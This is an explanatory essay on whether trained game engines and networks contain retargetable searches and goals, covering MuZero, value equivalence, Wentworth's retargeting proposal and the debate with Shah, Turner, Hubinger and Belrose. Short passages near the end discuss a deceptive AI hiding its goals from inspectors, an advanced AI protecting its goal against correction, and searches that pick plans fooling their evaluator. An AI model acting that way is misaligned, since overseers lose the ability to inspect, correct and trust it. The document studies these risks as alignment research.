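- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
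- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior and a value.

To look ahead, MuZero applies the representation function once to the current position, then applies the dynamics function once for each move it tries. Monte Carlo tree search selects those moves, as in AlphaZero. When AlphaZero's search reaches checkmate, the code for the rules supplies the exact result, but MuZero's search has only a predicted reward. A proven result therefore can't override a mistaken estimate during the search, and only further training on real games can correct it.

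For each training example, MuZero takes a stretch of a past game, computes the hidden state at its start and runs the dynamics function through the next five moves that were actually played. At every step, training reduces the sum of three errors:

- the predicted reward against the real reward, which in a board game is 0 until the end and then +1, 0 or −1;
- the value against the final result (or, in video games, against the rewards of the next several steps plus a search estimate of the rest);
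- the policy prior against the share of visits that each move received in the search.

MuZero's training loss has no term that compares the hidden state with the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the hidden state need not match the true state of the game or hold enough information to reconstruct what MuZero observed.

MuZero lost almost nothing by this on the objective it trained on. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games. In Go, its search matched one that used the real rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times the search time used in training. In the Atari games, searching beyond about 100 simulations did not improve play further, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model.

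### What the model is free to leave out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what such a model has to get right. Take a set of policies, meaning rules for choosing moves, and a set of functions v that score positions. Two models are *value equivalent* for these sets if, from every position and for every policy and function in them, both models give the same average of

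r + γ · v(s′)

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the position it leads to, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The models may predict different next positions, as long as the scores are the same.

Suppose White can play A or B. Each leaves Black a single legal reply, a king move to the same square, after which the same queen move gives checkmate. After B the king captures a pawn on that square, so White ends up with five pawns instead of the six left after A. A simplified model might treat both moves as leading to the position after A:

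| White's move | Win value, real rules | Win value, simplified model | Pawns left, real rules | Pawns left, simplified model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose two lines of play have the same rewards, values and best moves but leave the player with different numbers of pawns. MuZero's training would then allow the learned model to represent both resulting positions with the same hidden state. This simplified model would be as good as the real rules for a player who wants to win, but a player who wants to keep pawns couldn't use it to tell which line keeps more. A programmer couldn't fix this by later adding an output that counts pawns, because the output would receive the same hidden state for both positions.

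Value equivalence permits such mergers but doesn't require them. Pawns usually affect who wins, so a model trained on chess has to represent them in most positions. It is more likely to omit details that seldom affect the result.

Grimm and colleagues see the freedom to omit things as an advantage. In their experiments on small tasks, value-equivalent models led to better decisions than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had little capacity. They also proved that the choice of models narrows as the sets of policies and functions grow. If the environment has S states and A actions, the rewards are known, and the sets contain m independent policies and k independent functions, the number of quantities in the model that remain free is at most

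S · (S · A − m · k)

With 10 states, 4 actions and policies that cover every action, the limit is 360 for one function, 200 for five and 0 for ten, which leaves only the true model.

A new function adds no constraint if it is a weighted sum of the old ones. For example, the Armageddon setting in Leela Chess Zero computes a new score as a weighted sum of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A learned model that predicted all three correctly would also predict the new score correctly, provided the players' behaviour stayed the same. A count of pawns isn't a weighted sum of those chances, so the same model might still predict it incorrectly.

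Even with a single objective, training involves many value functions, because the value function changes as play improves. Grimm and colleagues note that MuZero trains on many policies and functions, and suggest that these may come close to covering what planning in a complex environment needs. If so, MuZero's model might be much more general than its objective.

To examine what MuZero's hidden states contain, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained a separate network to redraw the screen from them, without letting it influence MuZero. In the maze game Chaser, the hidden state gave the character's precise position at the current step but not five steps ahead. A version of MuZero that was also trained to redraw the screen kept the position at both. This was a visual comparison on two games, but it shows that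 training on reward, value and policy can leave out information as basic as the player's position.

### How the model handles unfamiliar behaviour

A model can also fail on a new objective because that objective leads to actions that were rare in training. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests this on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. The researchers trained 20 to 30 copies of MuZero on each task and compared the total reward that the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total that the real environment gave.

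When MuZero followed its usual behaviour, its predictions were nearly perfect over short sequences and got worse as the sequences approached the five or ten steps used in training. He et al. then tried every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger its prediction error.

Many of those sequences would be foolish under any objective, so the researchers also used models saved early in training to evaluate the better behaviour that the same copy learned later. The errors were large in the pole and spacecraft tasks but less noticeable in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the rewards to differ much.

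In the last experiment, on the search, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model. They then compared searches that used the policy prior with searches that gave every action an equal prior. With equal priors, the learned model worked to some extent on the pole task, though much less well than the real environment did. In the other two tasks, the search failed completely. From these results, He and colleagues conclude that the prior saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

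MuZero is harder to retarget than AlphaZero because it searches with a learned model instead of coded rules. With AlphaZero, a programmer can compensate for an out-of-date prior by making the search try more moves, and the rules remain correct for all of them. Doing the same with MuZero makes the search rely on parts of the model that training seldom tested. Keeping the old prior makes the predictions more accurate, but the search concentrates on moves that suited the old objective.

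He et al. never changed the objective, so the model errors they measured all concern the original reward. For a new reward, the model might also lack the relevant information. On the other hand, their tasks are small, and they caution that the results may not extend to models with additional training targets. MuZero's success with long searches in Go doesn't settle whether its model could serve a new objective, because those searches used the policy prior and the original objective.

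### Models trained on more than one task's rewards

Other systems learn how the environment behaves before anyone gives them a task. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea of reusing a model under a different reward to work from 1997. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) describes a design with separate modules for dynamics and reward. If only the reward changes, the designers keep the dynamics module and retrain the reward module, the value function and the policy.

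In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), an agent first explores by seeking out situations where several copies of its model make different predictions about what comes next. When it later receives a reward function, it can learn a policy by practising inside the model, with little or no further experience of the real environment, so the same model can serve several tasks.

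Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit of a similar approach in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*. They gave MuZero an extra training target, which was to predict its own encoding of later observations. It explored Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, for 150 million steps with a reward for novelty alone. It then had a million steps to learn the game's real tasks, such as gathering resources and making tools. Walker and colleagues compared this with agents that had no first phase, or that lacked a model in one of the phases:

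| Exploration phase | Task phase | Final reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | with a model | 8.5 |
| without a model | with a model | 9.3 |
| with a model | without a model | 5.0 |
| with a model | with a model | 12.7 |

Human experts score 14.3. The world model accounts for only part of the large gain from 8.5 to 12.7. Walker and colleagues repeated the task phase with parts of the network reset to random weights. Resetting the dynamics function lowered the results, and resetting the policy prior as well lowered them further. Keeping the old reward and value outputs made no visible difference. A prior learned from curiosity was apparently still useful for survival, perhaps because exploring had taught the agent many of the actions the tasks required.

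The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On a simulated desk task for a robot, where only the reward changed, the pre-trained agent learned faster but ended up no better than one trained from scratch. On robot-arm tasks with unfamiliar objects, it had only a slight advantage early on. No agent in the experiments explored for one task's reward and then switched to another's, so the results can't show how much worse an ordinary MuZero model would have been.

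Anand and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They trained MuZero on 45 robot-arm tasks, then tested it on new ones without further training. It succeeded 77.2% of the time on the old tasks and 17.7% on the new. Training the model to reconstruct its observations too raised success on the new tasks only to 18.5%. They suggest that value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks, but list other possible explanations, including training data that favoured the old tasks and the need to discover the new reward. A programmer who retargets a system would supply the new objective directly, so the 17.7% probably understates how useful the model could be.

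### What competence at many goals implies

If an agent can pursue many different goals, there is a mathematical reason to expect it to contain a general world model. The term *world model* is still ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use it for an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that an observer can compute such an estimate from the actions a sufficiently capable agent chooses for different goals.

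In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two bets. Suppose an action succeeds 70% of the time, and the agent will have to try it ten times. With its first move, the agent commits to either "at most k successes" or "more than k". When k is 6, a good agent picks "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. When k is 7, it picks "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. We can infer from this switch that the success rate is about 0.7.

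The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, and the probabilities never change;
- every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions;
- the agent takes a goal as input and always acts the same way given the same goal and history;
- for every goal made of up to n steps in sequence, or of alternatives between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

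The error in the estimate of P is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the last assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. This version also requires competence at far fewer goals.

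The theorem doesn't cover a MuZero trained only to win at chess, because that agent doesn't take goals as input. Richens and colleagues also prove that, in general, nothing about P can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. Even when the theorem applies, the estimated probabilities of rare events can have large relative errors, so the recovered model may be poor for an objective that depends on those events.

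The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, as Richens and colleagues stress. A version of Shannon's dictionary with a correct entry for every position and every goal would satisfy the theorem, though it contains no model as a separate part. An extracted model could in principle support planning for any objective, but extracting one for chess would require querying the agent about some 10^43 positions.

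### When a model can be reused

A world model trained on one objective can serve another if it has kept the distinctions the new objective needs and is accurate for the behaviour the new objective calls for. Training on observations helps the model keep those distinctions, and wide exploration helps make it accurate for a wider range of behaviour. Competence at many goals is evidence that a model meets both conditions, but success at a single goal is weak evidence that it meets either.

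If the new objective were to keep pawns, a MuZero trained on ordinary chess would probably meet the first condition fairly well, since pawns matter so much for winning. It would do worse on the second, because its training games would rarely include a player who gives up winning chances to protect every pawn. A programmer could check both conditions by training a small separate network to count White's pawns from the hidden states several moves ahead, once for typical moves and once for unusual ones.

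If the counts were accurate in both cases, the programmer could keep the model and retrain only the value function and the policy prior, perhaps through practice inside the model. If they were accurate only for typical moves, MuZero would need to play new games with the new objective. Its standard training would then change the model, the value function and the prior together, so the programmer would in effect be retraining the system rather than retargeting it.

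## The proposal to find a trained system's search and redirect it

A programmer can retarget a game engine because people wrote its search and know what its scores measure. In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed doing the same to a trained network in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calling the plan "Just Retarget the Search". Engineers would first have to find the network's search and learn what its scores measure.

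### Assumptions, steps and claims

Wentworth had noticed that people who propose complicated ways to align AI often add that their scheme would work much better with good interpretability tools, meaning tools for reading what a network computes. He argued that anyone who had such tools could skip the complicated schemes, given two assumptions:

- The AI has an internal concept of something we would want it to pursue, such as human values, the user's intention or *corrigibility* (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). This relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that many different minds that learn in the same environment end up with nearly the same concepts.
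- Training has given the AI a general-purpose search, one that accepts many different goals.

The plan then has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of the chosen target.
2. Find the search.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

Redirecting the search is easy in Shannon's chess program because the board code already represents pawns, subprogram T9 is the search, and the formula in subprogram T8 is its target.

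Wentworth claims that the plan removes the inner alignment problem entirely, because if engineers set the target by hand, it no longer matters which objective training instilled. They would still face *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing an objective people would be glad to see pursued. He criticizes other proposals for moving the hard part from one black box to another. His claim about inner alignment holds only if the search's target is the only thing that steers the AI, but in AlphaZero the policy prior also steers it.

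He concedes that the first step is probably more like writing a description in the AI's internal language than finding a ready-made concept. Some targets may be hard to describe that way, and he guesses that "user intention" would be easier than "human values". He also concedes that engineers would probably have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, while it was still forming, to keep a misaligned AI from emerging first.

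The choice of target worries him more. He would not want to try the plan on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Ideally, an AI given such a target would still let people correct it. He considers the plan better suited to moderately intelligent systems, which most rival schemes are also meant for. But the AI also has to be competent enough to cope with changes in its own concepts, or the target may lose its meaning when the AI learns a better way to describe the world.

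Either assumption could fail. Wentworth replies that such a failure would also damage many rival schemes, and that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The second reply depends on whether dangerous intelligence requires such a search. High skill doesn't always require one, at least in Go, where AlphaGo Zero's network played strongly without any search.

### His later posts

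In *The Plan* (2023), his account of his research strategy, Wentworth still hopes to end by retargeting the search. He says this depends on many training processes producing general-purpose search, but that the research would be valuable even if they don't. *The Plan* (2025), posted on 31 December that year, reports that little has changed.

The intended target may have changed, since a comment on *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) describes human values as something his plan "previously" involved. He has worked mainly on the first step. He thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a theory of abstraction that would let people translate reliably between a network's concepts and their own. By the end of 2025 he had partial results and was still looking for the next one to build on.

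### Shah's objection and the maze

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, commented on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that the plan was a useful baseline, but he doubted that the AI systems we care about would contain a retargetable search. He said the idea that they would is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and that the arguments for it are fairly weak.

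He also pointed out that a system limited to 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then whatever proposed those plans has already done most of the selection, and changing the target of the comparison doesn't change which plans are proposed. A short search in AlphaZero has the same problem if the prior is out of date.

Wentworth answered that search doesn't have to mean guessing plans and checking them. He gave the example of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route between two points. For each square it could examine next, A* adds two numbers:

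f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps from the start to that square, and h is an estimate of the steps still to go. The algorithm examines the square with the lowest f first.

Shah illustrated his point with A*. Anyone who changes the goal also has to change the heuristic h, and it isn't clear how, because a good h is specific to the setting and the goal. In a more powerful system, h would presumably be even more specialised.

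Wentworth replied that a program can generate h automatically by *relaxation*, which means dropping some of the problem's constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. For a maze, he dropped the walls and used the straight-line distance to the goal as h. If the only moves are up, down, left and right, the equivalent is the number of columns plus the number of rows between a square and the goal.

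In this invented maze, S is the start, O the old goal, N the new goal, and # a wall:

```
N # # # # # O
. # # # # # .
. # . S . # .
. . . # . . .
```

Each goal is seven steps from S, but only five if we ignore the walls. Suppose a programmer changes the goal from O to N:

| How the search estimates the remaining steps | Squares it examines before it reaches N |
| --- | --- |
| no estimate (h = 0) | 14 or 15 |
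| distance to O, ignoring walls | 15 |
| distance to N, ignoring walls | 8 or 9 |

(The counts include S and N. Where two counts are given, the number depends on how the search breaks ties.) With the old estimates, the search explores the whole route to O before it gets far towards N, which is the problem Shah describes. But the programmer doesn't have to design new estimates, because the same rule produces them from the new goal's position.

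An estimate that ignores walls is also never too high, because walls can only lengthen a route, and A* always finds a shortest route when its estimates are never too high. Estimates made for the old goal can be too high for the new one, so in a maze with several routes they could lead the search to a longer route.

Wentworth expanded on this in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, posted a few days after the proposal. He argued that heuristics depend mostly on the environment and only a little on the goal. For example, someone with a full calendar who needs groceries should find a free hour before choosing a shop. The same order works for a workout or a trip to the cinema, because the shortage of time affects all of them.

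Relaxation works in chess too, but less well. If we drop the rule that Black can capture White's pawns, the current pawn count is the upper limit that the pawn-keeping Stockfish could use. But at move ten, almost every line has a limit of seven or eight, so the limit barely helps the engine choose between moves. The relaxed problem ignores the opponent's captures, which are most of what makes chess difficult. Relaxation gives good guidance when the constraints it leaves out matter little, and for a game like chess a trained network does much better.

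### Two architectures

Shah then suggested that he and Wentworth might be imagining different systems. He described two:

- A system with a search routine. The rest of the system thinks of useful subgoals, turns each into a problem with a suitable heuristic, passes it to the routine and carries out the answer.
- A system that is one big search. It has a model of the world, a set of possible actions and a single goal function. It searches for the best plan, carries out the first action and repeats.

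If a system uses a search routine, Shah thought the difficult alignment work lay in the part that chooses subgoals, which retargeting might not change. If the whole system is one search, he asked why training would leave that search general. The search only ever serves one goal, so he reasoned that training should fill it with shortcuts for that goal.

Stockfish and AlphaZero are examples of the single search, and Stockfish's pruning margins and AlphaZero's priors are the kind of shortcut Shah expects. KataGo is a partial exception only because it trained on many values of komi.

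Wentworth said he meant the system with a search routine. He expected the routine to generate its own heuristics or draw on a library of general ones, and to produce many of the subgoals itself, because a common way to solve a problem is to search for solutions to its parts. Shah was surprised, since he couldn't see what such a system's objective would be. If engineers could replace the part that sets the routine's targets with a fixed concept without crippling the AI, he asked, why hadn't training already replaced it with a fixed concept of reward?

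Wentworth answered that engineers would redirect only the "outermost call", the one that starts the search. For example, a route planner asked to get from Los Angeles to Seattle may call itself to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. If engineers changed the destination to Denver in every call, the planner could no longer solve these smaller problems. If they changed it only in the first call, the planner would drop Sacramento and choose stops that suit a trip to Denver. This explains why a system might have a search that accepts many targets, but not what target training would put in the outermost call, which was the other half of Shah's question.

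The chess engines don't illustrate this kind of recursion. Stockfish's search calls itself at every half-move, but each call has the same objective, with the sign reversed for the other player. The engine never searches for a solution to a smaller problem with a different objective, such as trapping a bishop.

Shah granted that a trained system could have the structure Wentworth described, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. But he expected more problems to appear once somebody worked out the details, and he wasn't sure where concepts would be located in such a system. He also still expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to their training, with search in a minor role.

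### Could a person be redirected?

Shah had also asked whether Wentworth could easily retarget an adult human's search, given the ability to read and edit the person's brain. Shah expected the answer to be no. Wentworth thought it was basically yes, though the result would be "quite different from a human".

Wentworth's evidence was the variety of jobs that people can do. Benito, who works on the forum LessWrong, has had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, deal with neighbours' complaints about a party and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. He did most of the jobs on Wentworth's list decently despite doing them only once, so he can't have needed a new set of heuristics for each. Wentworth added that most people act mostly from cached habits. Someone whose search had a permanently fixed target would pursue it with a single-mindedness that normal people lack.

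But giving Benito a job doesn't change his outermost call. He presumably finds the housing because it serves something else he wants, and he might stop if it no longer did. His jobs are good evidence that people have a search that accepts many targets, but much weaker evidence that a person has one top-level target that somebody could overwrite.

Commenters on *The Plan* (2025) argued about this difference. One thought that a century of philosophy and neuroscience might let us edit a person's mind to make them work on a mathematical problem for ten minutes, but that a lasting change would be far harder. The person's old drives, habits and principles are spread throughout the mind and would take over again. Another pointed out that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had quite different goals, and that the resulting plans aren't much worse than their usual ones. An edit that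 started this kind of thinking and kept it going would redirect a lot of planning ability.

The first commenter replied by imagining a person alone for 50 years on a well-supplied island, whose mind has been edited in a way meant to keep them working on a hard problem in number theory. At some point the person will wonder why they are working on it. An editor can't simply remove that question, because a mathematician needs the same freedom to ask what is worth thinking about. False memories of a promised reward might keep the person going, but anyone who could make those memories convincing could probably offer a real reward instead.

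After several hours of thought, the commenter became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, as long as losing about nine-tenths of the person's effort was acceptable. Repeated edits over the 50 years also seemed more promising to the commenter than a single edit. Neither concession helps much with an AI that has to pursue human values indefinitely.

Steven Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023) opens with a different kind of edit, making a person love the moon. The edit changes how much the person values a concept and leaves the search unchanged. Byrnes intends the plan for AI systems that, like MuZero, learn both a world model and a value function. Programmers would have written the search themselves, so nobody would need to find one inside the trained network. Engineers would still need to find the right concept and decide how highly the AI should value it.

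### Is the target concept good enough?

A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. If MuZero's model had merged positions that differ only in an unimportant pawn, for example, a search aimed at its concept of pawns couldn't distinguish those positions either. An AI's concept of what a user wants might likewise cover both what the user would approve of on reflection and what the user says in the moment, if the two never differed in training. When the AI later learns to distinguish them, engineers can't be sure which one the search will aim for.

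Wentworth already expects to need repeated retargeting, which would give engineers a chance to notice the split and choose. They would have to understand the new concepts each time, and in *The Plan* (2023) he is sceptical of present methods. One technique, ROME, changes a fact stored in a language model by making a small edit to its weights. Wentworth says such techniques don't work very robustly, because the parts of a network that researchers choose to examine usually represent several things at once. He thinks researchers have to discover which parts a network actually uses as units.

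He is more optimistic about the concepts themselves, and one of his examples is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about how each one is moving, so an observer can soon predict the gas's behavior only from a few quantities, such as its energy, volume and number of molecules. This would be true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, so all of them have reason to use the same concepts.

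A commenter on the 2025 post accepted that such natural concepts exist but argued that human values depend on other concepts, such as love and humour, which may be natural for beings with human minds but much less so for an AI. Another said that an AI could have concepts of human values without our being able to point to them. The gas example doesn't answer either objection, because it concerns facts that any observer needs to make predictions. It better supports retargeting a search towards a physical quantity than towards human values.

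### Plans that exploit errors in the concept

In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Alex Turner argues against directing a superintelligence to find the plans that people, or a stand-in for them, would rate highest. Such an AI looks for high ratings, and a plan that tricks the evaluator can get a higher rating than any plan that does what the evaluator wanted.

Suppose a learned concept scores good plans at no more than 0.9 but mistakenly gives 1.0 to one harmful plan in a million. If the search draws plans at random and picks the one with the highest score, the danger grows with the number it compares:

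| Plans compared | Chance that the search picks a harmful plan |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% |

In KataGo, more search made mistaken scores less harmful, because the game eventually ends and the rules determine who won. A search aimed at a learned concept has no equivalent check, because it judges every plan only by the concept's own score.

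Wentworth's discussion of approximate targets in *The Plan* (2023) suggests a partial answer. Let U be the true value of a plan and V the score that the search uses, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If a is the plan with the highest V and b the plan with the highest U, then

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

so the chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best one. A small error that is small everywhere does little harm, however hard the system searches. The harmful plan in the example breaks the condition because its score is very wrong.

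Wentworth thinks that people can sometimes find definitions that hold up under this kind of pressure. For example, engineers who want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio might check that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an eavesdropper could still recover information from more complicated statistical patterns. *Mutual information* is a stricter measure that covers every statistical relationship. If it is zero between the leaked and internal signals, the eavesdropper learns nothing. Nobody has yet found a comparable definition of what a user intends.

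Another reply appears in a comment on Turner's related post, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. An AI that thought about its own methods would realise that searching all possible plans would probably turn up one that fools its evaluator, and so would choose a different method. But it has a reason to do so only if it treats the evaluation as an estimate of something else it cares about. If engineers have made the evaluation itself the goal, a plan that fools the evaluator counts as a success.

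Much therefore depends on what the third step connects the search to. Wentworth recognises this difficulty in another context, where he notes that someone who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy and would not be satisfied with only believing that it is. He thinks nobody has yet solved the general problem of tying an internal concept to the thing it stands for.

### Hidden aims and partial tools

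A further objection is that a deceptive AI might hide its goals from the people inspecting it. One suggested remedy is to run the tools almost continuously from the start of training, so that engineers see a goal forming before the AI can hide it. This could be very expensive. Another commenter on the proposal expected that a sufficiently advanced AI would protect whatever goal it had, so an early correction would last, though so would an early mistake. We can't learn much about this from game engines, because an engine like Stockfish has no model of the programmers who might edit it.

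Shah's other reason for preferring more complicated schemes was that they can use weak tools. In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A debater that could prove only that particular neurons were active could still warn the judge that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such a clue, because it requires engineers to identify both the search and the concept. Wentworth agreed that the choice between the approaches depends on two points, this one and whether a retargetable search exists.

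Incomplete retargeting can also leave the old and new objectives in conflict, as when a programmer reverses only AlphaZero's scores for finished games.

Partial knowledge of a search would still be useful. One commenter suggested that engineers who could detect a search and read its target, but not safely change it, could restart training with different settings whenever the target was wrong. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* describes a more modest scheme that would not require locating a search, in which a warning light comes on when a language model is simulating a character with bad intentions. The user could ignore the light while the model was writing a villain's lines for a comic, but if it came on while the model was helping to plan a disarmament conference, the user would discard the text and start again. The detector would have to catch nearly every real case but could tolerate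 some false alarms.

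## Whether training would put a goal in a separate part

Wentworth's plan to redirect a trained network assumes that training has given the network a search process whose target can be replaced. Programmers write a game engine's search and evaluation as separate parts. Training adjusts a network's weights according to how well the whole network performs, so a similar separation would arise only if it improved performance or was easy for training to reach.

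### The case for a separate search

Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally. In their terms, the *mesa-objective* is the objective that a learned search uses to compare options, and the *behavioral objective* is the one a system appears to pursue when observed from outside. Even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioral objective, to behave like a bottle cap, but only a system that searches has a mesa-objective.

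Their first reason to expect learned search concerns when the work of selecting good actions takes place. Training can do it in advance by tuning heuristics, or the network can do it on the spot by searching. In their model, training has P bits of selection to spend, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. The network faces N different situations. A search that contributes x bits each time it runs costs f(x) bits to build, so the total for each situation is

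(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and a 20-bit search costs 4,000 to build:

| Number of situations | Bits per situation, heuristics only | Bits per situation, with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 20.6 |

Training has to spread its tuning over every situation, while search puts all its effort into the current one. With these numbers, search is worthwhile when there are more than 200 situations.

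The model assumes that each situation needs a completely different policy, which is far from true of board games. Much of what a network learns in one Go position applies in others, and AlphaGo Zero's network played strongly without any search. Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy model, and it probably exaggerates the advantage of search wherever the same heuristics work in many situations.

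They also expect training to favour policies with short descriptions. A list of every turn through a long maze takes up a lot of space, while a procedure that can find a path through any maze may be short. Training could therefore produce a general path-finder even if it used only one maze.

Wentworth explains why training might tend to produce compact policies. In a network with 100 on-off switches instead of weights, a policy that needs 60 switches in particular positions leaves the other 40 free, so 2^40 settings produce it. A more compact policy that needs only 40 switches in particular positions is produced by 2^60 settings, about a million times as many. Training that starts from a random setting is therefore more likely to end up with the compact policy. When the training problems are varied, Wentworth expects compact policies to consist of a few general procedures, including a general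 search.

He adds that a search that calls itself on parts of a problem, like his route planner, has to take its target as an input, because each part has its own target. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, concludes that there would be some reason for even a system trained for one objective to keep its search separate from its target. The post also suggests that training can change a self-contained module without breaking the rest of the system.

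One obstacle is that training proceeds by small improvements, but a search algorithm may be useless until much of it is in place. In *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution developed planning gradually. They think a little planning must have helped animals long before humans existed, because otherwise mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's. They compare planning to reading a street map, which lets a driver work out a new journey instead of having to learn its turns from scratch.

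### What search costs

Ivan Vendrov disputes the step from compactness to search in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). A short program can take very long to run, as one that sorts a list by random shuffling does. Programmers often accept slow code because their time is more expensive than the computer's, but gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, has to work within a fixed amount of computation. In Vendrov's illustration, the network gets at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Using some of that computation to compare plans leaves less for running a better policy.

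Hubinger and colleagues had already predicted that pressure to run quickly would make learned search less likely, because training would work out useful heuristics beforehand. So the two sides agree about the direction of both pressures but disagree about which is stronger. Vendrov acknowledges that nobody really knows what kind of program gradient descent favours in realistic settings. He also makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where heuristics save little computation and a network might well learn to search.

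The design of current networks also weakens Wentworth's argument about search calling itself. A programmer can write a search routine once and call it repeatedly. But a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes information through its layers in one direction, and each layer has its own weights. *Searching for Search* points out that a transformer that needed an evaluation function at several stages of a single prediction would have to learn it separately for each stage. Each use would take up roughly as much space as the first, so reusing the search would save much less space.

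Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov uses it to mean a process that evaluates many candidates before choosing one. He doubts that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, does anything like this, although it plays at a superhuman level. Wentworth uses it to mean any procedure that accepts a wide range of problems and returns solutions. People solve hard problems mainly by thinking about subproblems and analogies, and may evaluate only a few dozen complete options. Wentworth counts that as search, but Vendrov considers it not very search-like.

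A system can have a replaceable goal without comparing many plans, or any. A thermostat just compares the room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off, and anyone can change the target by turning the dial. Vendrov allows that gradient descent might favour systems of this kind, which represent a desired outcome and act to reduce the distance from it. So even if his argument about search is right, a trained system could still have a separate target.

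We don't know what form a target would take if a network did learn one. In Monte Carlo tree search the target is a scoring function, and in A* it is a location. *Searching for Search* suggests that a learned search might work with constraints or abstractions instead of complete plans, so researchers looking for something like a chess engine's evaluation function might not recognise the target.

### The attack on the goal slot

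Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise the idea of a separate goal in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They use the term *goal realism* for the view that an AI's goal is a distinct thing inside it that explains its behaviour. They hold the opposite view, *goal reductionism*, which says that an AI learns many heuristics that apply in particular contexts, and that people talk about its goal to summarise the resulting behaviour.

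Their practical objection is that a slot for arbitrary goals is inefficient. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says that a fully flexible system has to keep information that is irrelevant to its present goal in case another goal needs it, and has to forgo shortcuts that only work for the present goal. Engines trained only to win can avoid both inefficiencies. MuZero's training allows it to merge positions that differ only in details irrelevant to winning, and AlphaZero's policy prior saves simulations by giving little weight to moves that rarely win. This counts strongly against complete flexibility, but a system could still have a slot that accepts a limited family of goals, as KataGo's komi input does.

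Belrose and Pope argue that even a system with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in any ordinary sense. They imagine a hospital's planning system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. If N is small, the chosen plan will mostly reflect what the language model typically proposes. If N is enormous, the system will find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the room endlessly and never operate. They don't expect the system to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because there is no reason the classifier would give such a plan an extreme score.

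The planner does have a separate part, however. An engineer could swap in a classifier that estimates cost, and the system would start choosing plans that look cheap. The example shows that the part's label can be a poor guide to what the whole system does, but not that the part doesn't exist. One critic thought the essay's view of goals was probably mostly true of language models but false of humans.

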